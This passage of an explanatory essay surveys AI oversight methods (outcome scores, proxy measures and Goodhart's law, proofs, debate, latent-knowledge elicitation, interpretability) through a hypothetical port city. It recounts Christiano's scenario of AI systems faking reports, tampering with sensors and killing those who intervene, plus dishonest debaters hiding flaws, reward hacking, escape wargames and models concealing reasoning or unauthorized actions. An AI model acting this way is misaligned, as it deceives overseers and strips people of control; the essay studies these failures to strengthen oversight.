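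The scores also exposed a weakness in a European AI system, which predicted storm paths well but forecast storm strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms. Its developers found the bias and wrote a correction, which cut the error to a third when they tested it on the 2025 storms. The scores can also show when forecasters are wrong. Hogsett said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast beats any individual model, but the center's own figures for 2025 show that this wasn't true for storm paths at several time ranges.

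This works because hurricane forecasting has some unusual features. The result arrives within days. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, fewer than usual but still enough to tell skill from luck. Satellites and aircraft that the model doesn't control record where the storm went. The forecast also can't change the storm's path, though it may lead a town to evacuate.

Mistakes are harder to excuse, because people can die when a forecast is wrong. But forecasters can stop relying on a model that does badly. They issue a new forecast six hours later, and they compare the AI models with physics-based ones that make different errors.

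Even here, the distance score doesn't measure how much a computer model's forecast can swing back and forth between updates, which makes it hard to decide whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors but at first jumped around far more than the official forecast. Lowry explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. Forecasters make that trade because they know people use forecasts for decisions like whether to evacuate.

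Outcome-based control needs results that come quickly, independent measurements that the system can't tamper with, and errors that people can survive and undo. The price of bread in the port city meets these conditions fairly well. The pension fund doesn't, because the pensions fall due in thirty years and the trustees get the balance from the system that manages the money. Crime figures don't either if the patrol drones help decide which incidents to record. The grain reserve may not face a real test until a famine, when an error could kill people.

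### Getting what you measure

A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for what people care about. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that AI could cause a slow catastrophe by making proxies much easier to pursue than the things they stand for.

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because they soon find out how Bob votes. They can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would help build the society he wants, because no quick result shows which conversations helped. To do that, they have to understand what they are doing and why it should work.

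Christiano gave five pairs of goals, which could come apart in the port city like this:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure | How they could separate |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true | An agent learns which arguments win council votes, including false ones |
| Making people feel less uncertain | Increasing what they know | The mayor's morning report sounds confident about everything |
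| Reported life satisfaction | A good life | The survey always arrives the day after a public payment |
| Fewer reported crimes | Less crime | Reporting a burglary takes four hours |
| Wealth on paper | Control over resources | The pension fund owns shares that its trustees can't sell or vote |

Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can search through a huge number of strategies, while human reasoning about what people want gets no such boost. For a while, people would notice the problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. Eventually this work would become too complex for them, and they would hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error from something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because the appearance of prosperity is itself easy to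 measure.

AI can also improve measurement, which makes the outcome less certain. The port city could interview every burglary victim instead of counting police forms, or send an inspector to weigh the grain. For many goals that are hard to measure, evidence also appears later, such as when a pensioner tries to spend the money. Societies have long relied on rough proxies, such as exam results and GDP, without disaster, but it is unclear how much damage these proxies do when a powerful system tries to maximize them.

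### How selection magnifies errors

A small calculation helps answer this. Suppose the port city tests 1,000 designs for its food system and adopts the one with the highest score, where

score = true value + error.

Suppose that value and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Let the standard deviation of the value, a measure of how widely designs differ, be one unit, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the error in the same units.

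The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²), so the winner's score is about 3.24 × √(1 + *s*²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + *s*²) of that score comes from true value, so the winner's expected true value is about 3.24/√(1 + *s*²).

| Spread of the error (*s*) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value when choosing from a million designs |
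|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

When the error is as large as the spread of true values, the city gets a design about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, but its score is twice that. When the error is three times as large, the true value falls to about 1.0, and the score is ten times the true value. Even then, the council does better than by choosing at random. Testing more designs helps, but measuring them more accurately helps more. With *s* at 3, testing a thousand times as many designs raises the true value from 1.0 to 1.5, while cutting the error to *s* = 1 raises it to 2.3.

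This fairly comforting result depends on how the errors are distributed. Normal errors have light tails, so extreme ones are too rare to matter much. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, a few errors are enormous. If one design in a thousand has an error hundreds of times the usual size, that design will nearly always score highest, though its true value will be about average. Testing more designs then mostly turns up bigger errors.

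Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a version of the contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for the training of language models. If errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, selecting for ever higher scores raises true value without limit. If the tails are heavy, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before training. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that people can optimize a flawed measure as hard as they like when its errors have light tails, but should limit how hard they optimize it when the tails are heavy.

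True value can even fall as the measured score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated when errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows errors to depend on the goal and works through a case in which the options with the least true value tend to have the largest errors, so choosing the highest score means choosing the worst option. This could happen with restaurant inspections if the dirtiest kitchens had the most reason to fake their records.

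None of these results shows how heavy the tails are in real institutions, but tampering is an obvious way to produce heavy ones. A faulty thermometer might be a few degrees out, but someone who controls it can make it show any temperature. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that algorithms that change their surroundings, such as the recommendation systems of social networks, also produce heavy tails by creating feedback loops. DeepMind's model can't affect a hurricane or the instruments that measure it, but an agent that runs both the food supply and the warehouse sensors could tamper with the readings and create feedback loops.

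### A world where every report is good

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes how a competent society might try to prevent such tampering and still lose control. Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI better, and the outcome is worse than he expected.

The scenario begins with a boom in which AI systems build factories, invest money and design weapons. At first people can follow what is happening. Then the designs and investment arguments become too strange to evaluate, so people judge them by their results. They check whether companies pay their shareholders, whether customers like the products, and whether cities survive in war games.

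Frauds soon appear. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything look fine.

People fix these problems sensibly. They penalise an AI system whenever a fraud comes to light later, and train on the corrected accounts. They add satellites, put cameras in auditors' offices and audit the auditors. The systems learn that a good report today counts for little if something looks suspicious next year. When drones start kidnapping and extorting people, new rules make every attack traceable to somebody who will be held responsible. The attacks stop, although nobody really understands the rules.

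As the economy grows, machines build the sensors, the communication lines and the systems of accountability. For a time, human and AI watchdogs can explain why a small incident might lead to a large one, and people act on their warnings. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. An AI auditor trained to be suspicious always finds a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand, while other auditors never find one. People who take a factory apart don't recognise the machinery and can't tell whether it makes household goods or weapons.

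Finally, machines disable or take over the sensors and fill the records with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Until then, any disaster that a camera would record has appeared in the forecasts, and the systems have prevented it.

The society in the story most needed human understanding when deciding what to measure next. Penalties and cameras can only train agents to avoid failures that somebody will eventually record. To close a gap in the sensors, someone has to imagine a failure that nothing yet records, or recognise that a warning about one is genuine. Christiano treats this as the only real way to improve the sensors, and in his story people do it far too slowly. In the port city, someone might need to ask whether anyone has looked inside the grain store this year, even though every figure on food is excellent.

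#### How plausible each step is

The early steps are plausible. Forecasters already rely on a model they can't explain, because its results are good, and fraud is a risk whenever someone is rewarded based on a number. Penalties would probably deter many frauds that would be discovered within a few years.

Christiano's next and less secure assumption is that the AI systems in the story keep caring about how things look to people, even in situations unlike any in their training. He expects some AI safety researchers to find this very implausible. The systems might instead care only about the record of their own rewards, or have some unrelated goal and behave well until they have enough power to pursue it. Christiano thinks such systems would usually fail earlier, and that adding sensors would do less to stop them. But training could also turn out better than in the story. If honest reports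 were the surest way to avoid penalties in thousands of different situations, some systems might become honest.

People have some control over whether machines build all the sensors. The port city could keep some instruments that people make and read themselves, even if they were worse than the automatic ones. This should work well for food, because people know when they are hungry even if the reports are wrong. It would work badly for the factory that might be making weapons, because the inspectors wouldn't know what they were looking at. The story is therefore more convincing about military and public safety than about most necessities.

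People can't tell real warnings from false ones only if they can't check an AI system's explanation of a danger. Methods for checking reasoning are meant to prevent this, so whether it happens depends on how well they work. The story gives no reason to think they must fail, though Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that the alignment problem will prove too hard to solve.

The ending has the least support. It requires enough AI systems to tamper with the sensors at about the same time, without the rest raising an alarm that anyone hears, even though rival companies and countries would own many of them. Systems that all learned to prevent bad reports might have similar reasons to tamper. But an agent rewarded for catching tampering would have a reason to expose it. How far people could rely on AI systems to audit one another is a separate problem.

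Christiano set the story over roughly three years, which he thought was a bit fast. He thought it would be much less frightening over thirty years, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubted that society would be as competent as the one he described, and thought everything might become a mess much earlier, with AI systems openly stealing and committing fraud. That would also be terrible, but people would at least know that something was wrong.

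### Measuring human influence itself

If good results can hide a loss of control, people might try to measure their influence directly. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there is no widely accepted way to do this. Kulveit and colleagues want figures such as AI's share of GDP, which would show how much AI does. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures don't separate uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. For example, if everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may just be getting more done.

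One formal approach looks at how much a person's actions change what happens. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much better an observer could predict the future by knowing what the person did. This separates having control from being well looked after. Suppose residents of the port city always find bread in the shops. They would score well on a measure of what they can get, but if the bread would be there however they voted, shopped or complained, their empowerment over it would be zero.

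But empowerment doesn't take into account what people want. Someone who could set the colour of every street light would score highly, even if they cared only about their rent. Another measure, called POWER, averages how well a person could do across many possible goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that POWER doesn't separate control from luck, because a person who would get large rewards whatever they did also scores highly. Both measures would also be very hard to calculate for a whole city.

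Moon and Boudreaux instead look at who can settle a decision. They call a group a decisive coalition if its agreement is enough to settle the decision, and a minimal one if losing any member would leave it unable to do so. Suppose the port city's council has nine members and decides by majority. Any five members form a minimal coalition, so there are 126 minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. If the council can act only with a safety agent's approval, every minimal coalition includes the agent. If the agent may act alone in an emergency, it is a minimal coalition by itself. Tracking these changes over the years could reveal a trend that is not visible in any single rule change.

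Their model also covers agenda control, in which an AI system decides which options reach the people who vote. In the extreme case, one minimal coalition decides everything. They recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in decisions about government, war and essential services, and testing whether organisations could return decisions to people. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a broader measure that would combine several kinds of power over AI and track how they shift between groups.

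Any of these measures could become a bad proxy too. If the law requires five human signatures, every document will have five even when nobody reads it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests a better test, which is to send overseers decisions they ought to reject and see whether they do. For example, the mayor's office could slip a plan with an obvious fault into the morning's approvals. One reader replied that this would mostly catch the failures testers expect. It would miss an overseer who spots the fault but stays quiet for fear of liability, or an office that takes months to respond.

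The best recent data concern individuals rather than institutions. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

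These figures mostly measure risk, because the researchers couldn't see what users did next. They found signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that the user's own values didn't support in 0.018%. In the second group, some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it. The true numbers are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. Claude also classified the conversations, so the classifier wasn't fully independent of the system being studied, though the researchers checked a sample against human ratings and found close agreement.

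In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different kinds of people may have started sending in ratings. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that judged its assistant by those ratings alone would reward the conversations most likely to weaken its users' control over their own lives.

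## Checking work that people could not do themselves

Results often come too late to be useful, and sometimes an AI system can fake them. So the port city's council would want to check some work before relying on it, even when the agents doing it are far more capable than anyone on the council. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer check the work of a more capable AI. These methods depend on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

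Suppose the routing agent has to plan 400 bread deliveries for 60 trucks, so that every shop opens with fresh bread and no driver works more than nine hours. Finding such a plan might take a vast search, but a clerk can check it by hand in an afternoon by adding up each driver's hours and ticking off the shops. Mathematics has more extreme cases. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

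The clerk can confirm that the plan works but can't rule out a cheaper one. Ruling something out is harder than showing that it exists, because it means covering every case instead of finding one example. This is a problem with AI agents because people often want to confirm that something is absent, such as a back door in the payment software or a theft from the pension fund.

### Proofs that a small program can check

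A proof can cover every case at once. To show that two even numbers always add up to an even number, nobody has to try every pair. The first number is 2*m* and the second is 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. In a formal proof, each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program checks that it does. If someone ended this proof with 2(*m* + *n*) + 1, the program would reject it.

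The best-known program of this kind is Lean, which dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits it with easing a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers can't personally verify every result they use. Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, is a small program that people have examined closely. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, their notes for an MIT lecture, explain that people who trust this kernel don't have to trust the proofs it checks. Whoever wrote a proof can therefore be careless, dishonest or much cleverer than the reader. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model makes up a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

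Computer checking has already changed how mathematicians find out whether something is true. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says it took months of painstaking work to verify. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* A month later OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. No group of referees could read so many quickly, but about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. A proof checker won't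 accept a step that depends on a wrong sign, which a tired reader can easily miss.

### Proofs about software

The same method works on software, because programs are precise enough to prove theorems about. Until recently, it took too much work for nearly everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. It also describes how Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

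The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. A fuzz test that finds no crash shows only that the inputs it tried were harmless. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project turned these tests into formal statements that no input of up to 64 megabytes can make the program fail. Claude then had to prove each statement. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

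Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to 180 million lines. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 17 years to finish them, but nobody has to read them because the checker verifies them. In the process, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

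According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 particular ways into the 123 libraries, running on a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. They show that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that its results are correct, so a program could calculate everyone's food payment wrongly and still satisfy them.

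Google DeepMind went further and used AI agents to prove properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. A person guided an AI agent in writing the specification, which is the exact statement of what the code must do. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs against the specification that people had approved. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That is 0.4% of the total, but it would still fill a book of some 500 pages.

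### Whether the statement is the right one

A checker cannot determine whether people have asked for the right thing. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the kernel guarantees the statement written in Lean, while a person has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture named in the title. The checker does not flag a mismatch, which leaves "a theorem that is true and off target". Some shortcuts are easier to catch. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets an author skip part of a proof, which leaves anything built on that part unproved, but a simple search will find the placeholder.

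A compression program can meet an incomplete specification without compressing anything. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by Lean's chief architect, describes a general-purpose AI that converted the compression program zlib into Lean and then proved it correct for every possible input. One natural requirement for such a program is that compressing a file and then decompressing it must give back the original. But a program that did nothing would also meet this requirement, since it would return every file unchanged. To rule it out, somebody has to remember to require that files get smaller, and then decide which files and by how much.

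In the port city, the council might ask for a proof that the payment software pays every eligible household by the first of the month. The proof could be correct and 300 families could still go unpaid, because another agent has dropped them from the register. This kind of fault is a logic bug, a conflict between what software does and an unwritten rule about what it should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the world and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified",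 because people mean so many different things by it.

An agent can satisfy the letter of a specification and defeat its purpose, just as it can with a proxy measure. But a specification has some advantages over a score. It is fixed in advance, it can be much shorter than the work it governs, and outsiders can look for flaws in it before anyone relies on it. The council could pay people for each bad payment program they write that meets the specification. It could also check whether the specification would have ruled out last year's scandals. The people doing this work need to understand what the payments are for, but not how the software makes them.

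In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to how AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, had already called for action on the challenges AI poses to mathematical research. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), a co-author of the declaration, describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

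This has limited force as an objection to using proofs for control. The council needs the payment software to work, and a correct proof is enough for that even if nobody understands it. Understanding matters more when circumstances change. Suppose an agent proves that a dam's gates will always open in time, assuming that the river never rises more than a metre an hour. If loggers then clear the forest upstream, the proof is still valid, but the assumption may no longer be true. Someone who knows why the proof needed that assumption will think to check it.

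### Debate between AI systems

Most of what a council has to decide can't be written as a theorem. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue a question in front of a person, who decides which is right. They hoped an honest AI could show the judge a flaw in a dishonest argument, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

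The idea works best on a long calculation. Suppose an AI system, the claimant, takes a million steps to work out what the pension fund owes. Another AI, the challenger, says the answer is wrong. A person checking one step a second, day and night, would need more than eleven days, so the judge instead asks the claimant for its intermediate result after step 500,000.

The challenger has done the same calculation and compares results. If they differ, the claimant made a mistake in the first half. If they agree, the mistake is in the second half. The judge then asks for the result in the middle of the disputed half, and the challenger again picks a side. After ten rounds fewer than 1,000 steps remain in dispute, and after twenty only one does, because halving twenty times divides the calculation by 1,048,576. In that step the claimant added 86 to 4,117 and got 4,213, which the judge can see is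 wrong.

If the claimant's answer is wrong, then at every stage at least one half of the disputed part must contain an error, and a challenger that knows where the error is can keep choosing that half. If the answer is right, the last step will be correct whichever halves the challenger chooses, and the challenger loses. The claimant also must not change its earlier answers after seeing which halves the challenger chooses.

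Debates in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a single line, which calls outside code. The first cites the documentation for that code, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version. A person can look up the version number in a minute without reading the rest of the program.

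#### What the theory shows

Irving and colleagues describe the idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. A judge who reads an argument from a single AI can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof short enough to check. With ideal debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is far larger. PSPACE covers everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

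Games like chess illustrate how a debate can let people judge an answer they could not work out themselves. A complete winning strategy has far too many branches for anyone to write down or read. But if two perfect players disagree about who is winning, they can play on, and a beginner can see who gets checkmated. Their game, like a debate, follows only one branch, but that branch settles the question because both players choose their best moves.

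The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can answer whatever comes up. It also assumes that the judge correctly answers the simple questions at the end, and that the debaters really oppose each other. Real AI systems have limited computing power, real judges have prejudices, and two copies of one model might collude or share a blind spot.

#### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

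The assumption of unlimited computing power matters because, without it, a challenger may be able to tell that a claim is false but not find the error. Suppose the claimant says that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both AI systems can tell that the claim is false. The claimant divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. To win, the challenger has to point to the range that does. This requires factoring the number, which is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on the difficulty. The challenger can only guess, and after several rounds it will almost certainly have chosen a range with no factor in it. The judge then checks the claimant's statement about that range, finds that it is true, and rules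 for the claimant.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard parts, so that everyone knows there is a flaw in the argument but nobody can find it. The pension calculation was free of this problem only because the challenger could redo it. The problem arose unintentionally in earlier debate experiments. An investment agent could easily create a similar problem by making 10,000 individually reasonable claims about why a fund is safe.

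One earlier solution made debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which lost the advantage of examining only one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two AI systems different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into parts, as before. The estimator only says how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too high or too low. The prover breaks that part down further, and the estimator gives new probabilities, which together imply a new figure for the part. The prover gains points from the estimator if the figure moves in the predicted direction and loses points if it moves the other way. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's figure.

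Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which one. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover repeats the trick on that part, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains very little this way, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold off a dishonest prover on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

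The drawback is that some honest arguments also fail. If an argument needs ten statements, all of them true, and an estimator gives each a 10% chance of being wrong, these doubts could add up to near certainty that something is wrong. An honest prover therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε* whenever each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

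Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* = 4 however many studies there are. But if an argument needs all of its *q* parts to be true, then *ρ* = *q*, and adding parts makes it more fragile. The method therefore works badly for long chains of exact reasoning and well for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates might use Lean for the mathematical parts and the estimator for the rest.

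The guarantees have other limits. In the theorem, each extra part at a given level multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by more than eight, so the prover can use only a few parts at a time. The results also hold only on average, so they do not guarantee a correct verdict in every case. That may be good enough for training an AI on thousands of questions, but it is less reassuring for a single decision that could kill people. The first version of the main theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026, about a year after the original.

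### How the gap in ability affects oversight

Experiments on debate can only use today's AI systems and judges, so researchers study how success changes as the gap between overseer and worker grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat it. They measured the gap in general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

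| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Although Debate's result looks much better than those of the other games, the judge gained almost nothing from listening, because a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The estimates are also generous because they allow for intermediate overseers and assume the best number of steps. People trust a weak model to check a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to work, so if each worked 90% of the time, a chain of ten would work only 35% of the time.

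The games also differ in who benefits from more ability. In most of the debate tests, better judges did better, while better debaters were no more persuasive. In the code game, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because weak models often wrote back doors that didn't work. Stronger models were no better at hiding the back doors that did work. These results come from models that are now old and had been told to play a part, so they are weak evidence about how well people could oversee the agents of an AI-run society. They do show that how well oversight works depends heavily on the task, and that people should prefer tasks that favour the overseer.

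Engels and colleagues add a formula for repeated risks. If every new generation of AI has some chance of escaping oversight for good, the chance that humans are still in control shrinks with each generation. At a 1% risk per generation, it falls to one half after 69 generations, or about 17 years if a new generation arrives every three months. A check that usually works may therefore not be enough, although the real risk might fall with experience or rise with the gap in ability.

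#### Human judges and AI judges

People may be better judges than these games suggest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve.

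The debates helped, but the judges still got more than two in five questions wrong. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people cast weighted votes after a debate. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up their answers more often when they had started out right than when they had started out wrong.

In most settings, AI judges did not gain as much from debate as people did. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because an AI-run society would produce far too many disputes for human judges to hear, and the obvious remedy is to use AI judges.

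*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with an AI judge on five pairs of models, using code and logic problems whose answers a computer could confirm. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's points as claims to check. In the other two pairs, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic, and debate made no difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A different format may help the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This improved on debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate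 for stronger ones.

These results fit the pension example, where the judge only checked a sum and never compared how eloquent the AIs were. In the port city, a debate about whether a bridge is safe should end with a check that a person can do, such as measuring a crack. If it ends with a councillor deciding which AI sounds more reasonable, the theory gives no reason to trust the result.

Debate might be more useful in training, where it can shape how AI systems behave before they do any work. In a review of the field, Carro and colleagues report that one team found the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward without doing what people wanted. They add that another team's debaters got better at mathematics but learned to exploit weaknesses in the AI judging them.

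### Getting a model to reveal what it knows

In debate, one AI system can contradict another. It might be simpler to find out what the system itself knows. If the food agent has learned that the grain store is empty, that fact is presumably stored in some form in the numbers inside it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the difficulty of extracting it.

Suppose people train a second program, the reporter, to read the food agent's internal activity and answer questions about the grain store. They train it on cases where inspectors know the right answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One translates the information in the agent's internal activity into answers, while the other answers with whatever an inspector looking at the camera would believe.

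| Situation | Reporter that translates | Reporter that predicts the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Store full, camera working | "Full" | "Full" |
| Store empty, camera working | "Empty" | "Empty" |
| Store empty, camera showing an old recording | "Empty" | "Full" |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and if the inspectors don't know about the recording, they will mark the wrong reporter as correct. The council could stage some cases by secretly swapping the recording, so that it knows the truth. This would rule out a reporter that imitates a naive inspector, but not one that imitates the best-informed person in the city. That reporter would still disagree with the correct one about any trick that nobody in the city could see through, which is when people would most need the right answer.

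People could avoid relying on such training if they could read the agent's internal workings directly. Interpretability research tries to make this possible. Its most ambitious version aimed to break a model into parts that people can understand and explain how those parts work together, but the leading teams have moved away from that aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving more immediate problems.

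Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. It now focuses on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has become more urgent. Overseers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

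The newer tools look for particular signs rather than trying to explain everything. One of them, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in a model's activity partway through its work would affect what it goes on to write, and uses this to list the concepts the model seems to be using. For example, if someone asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a good lens might show "France" before the model answered "Paris". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activity into groups and mostly ignores those that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed these unspoken intermediate steps more reliably.

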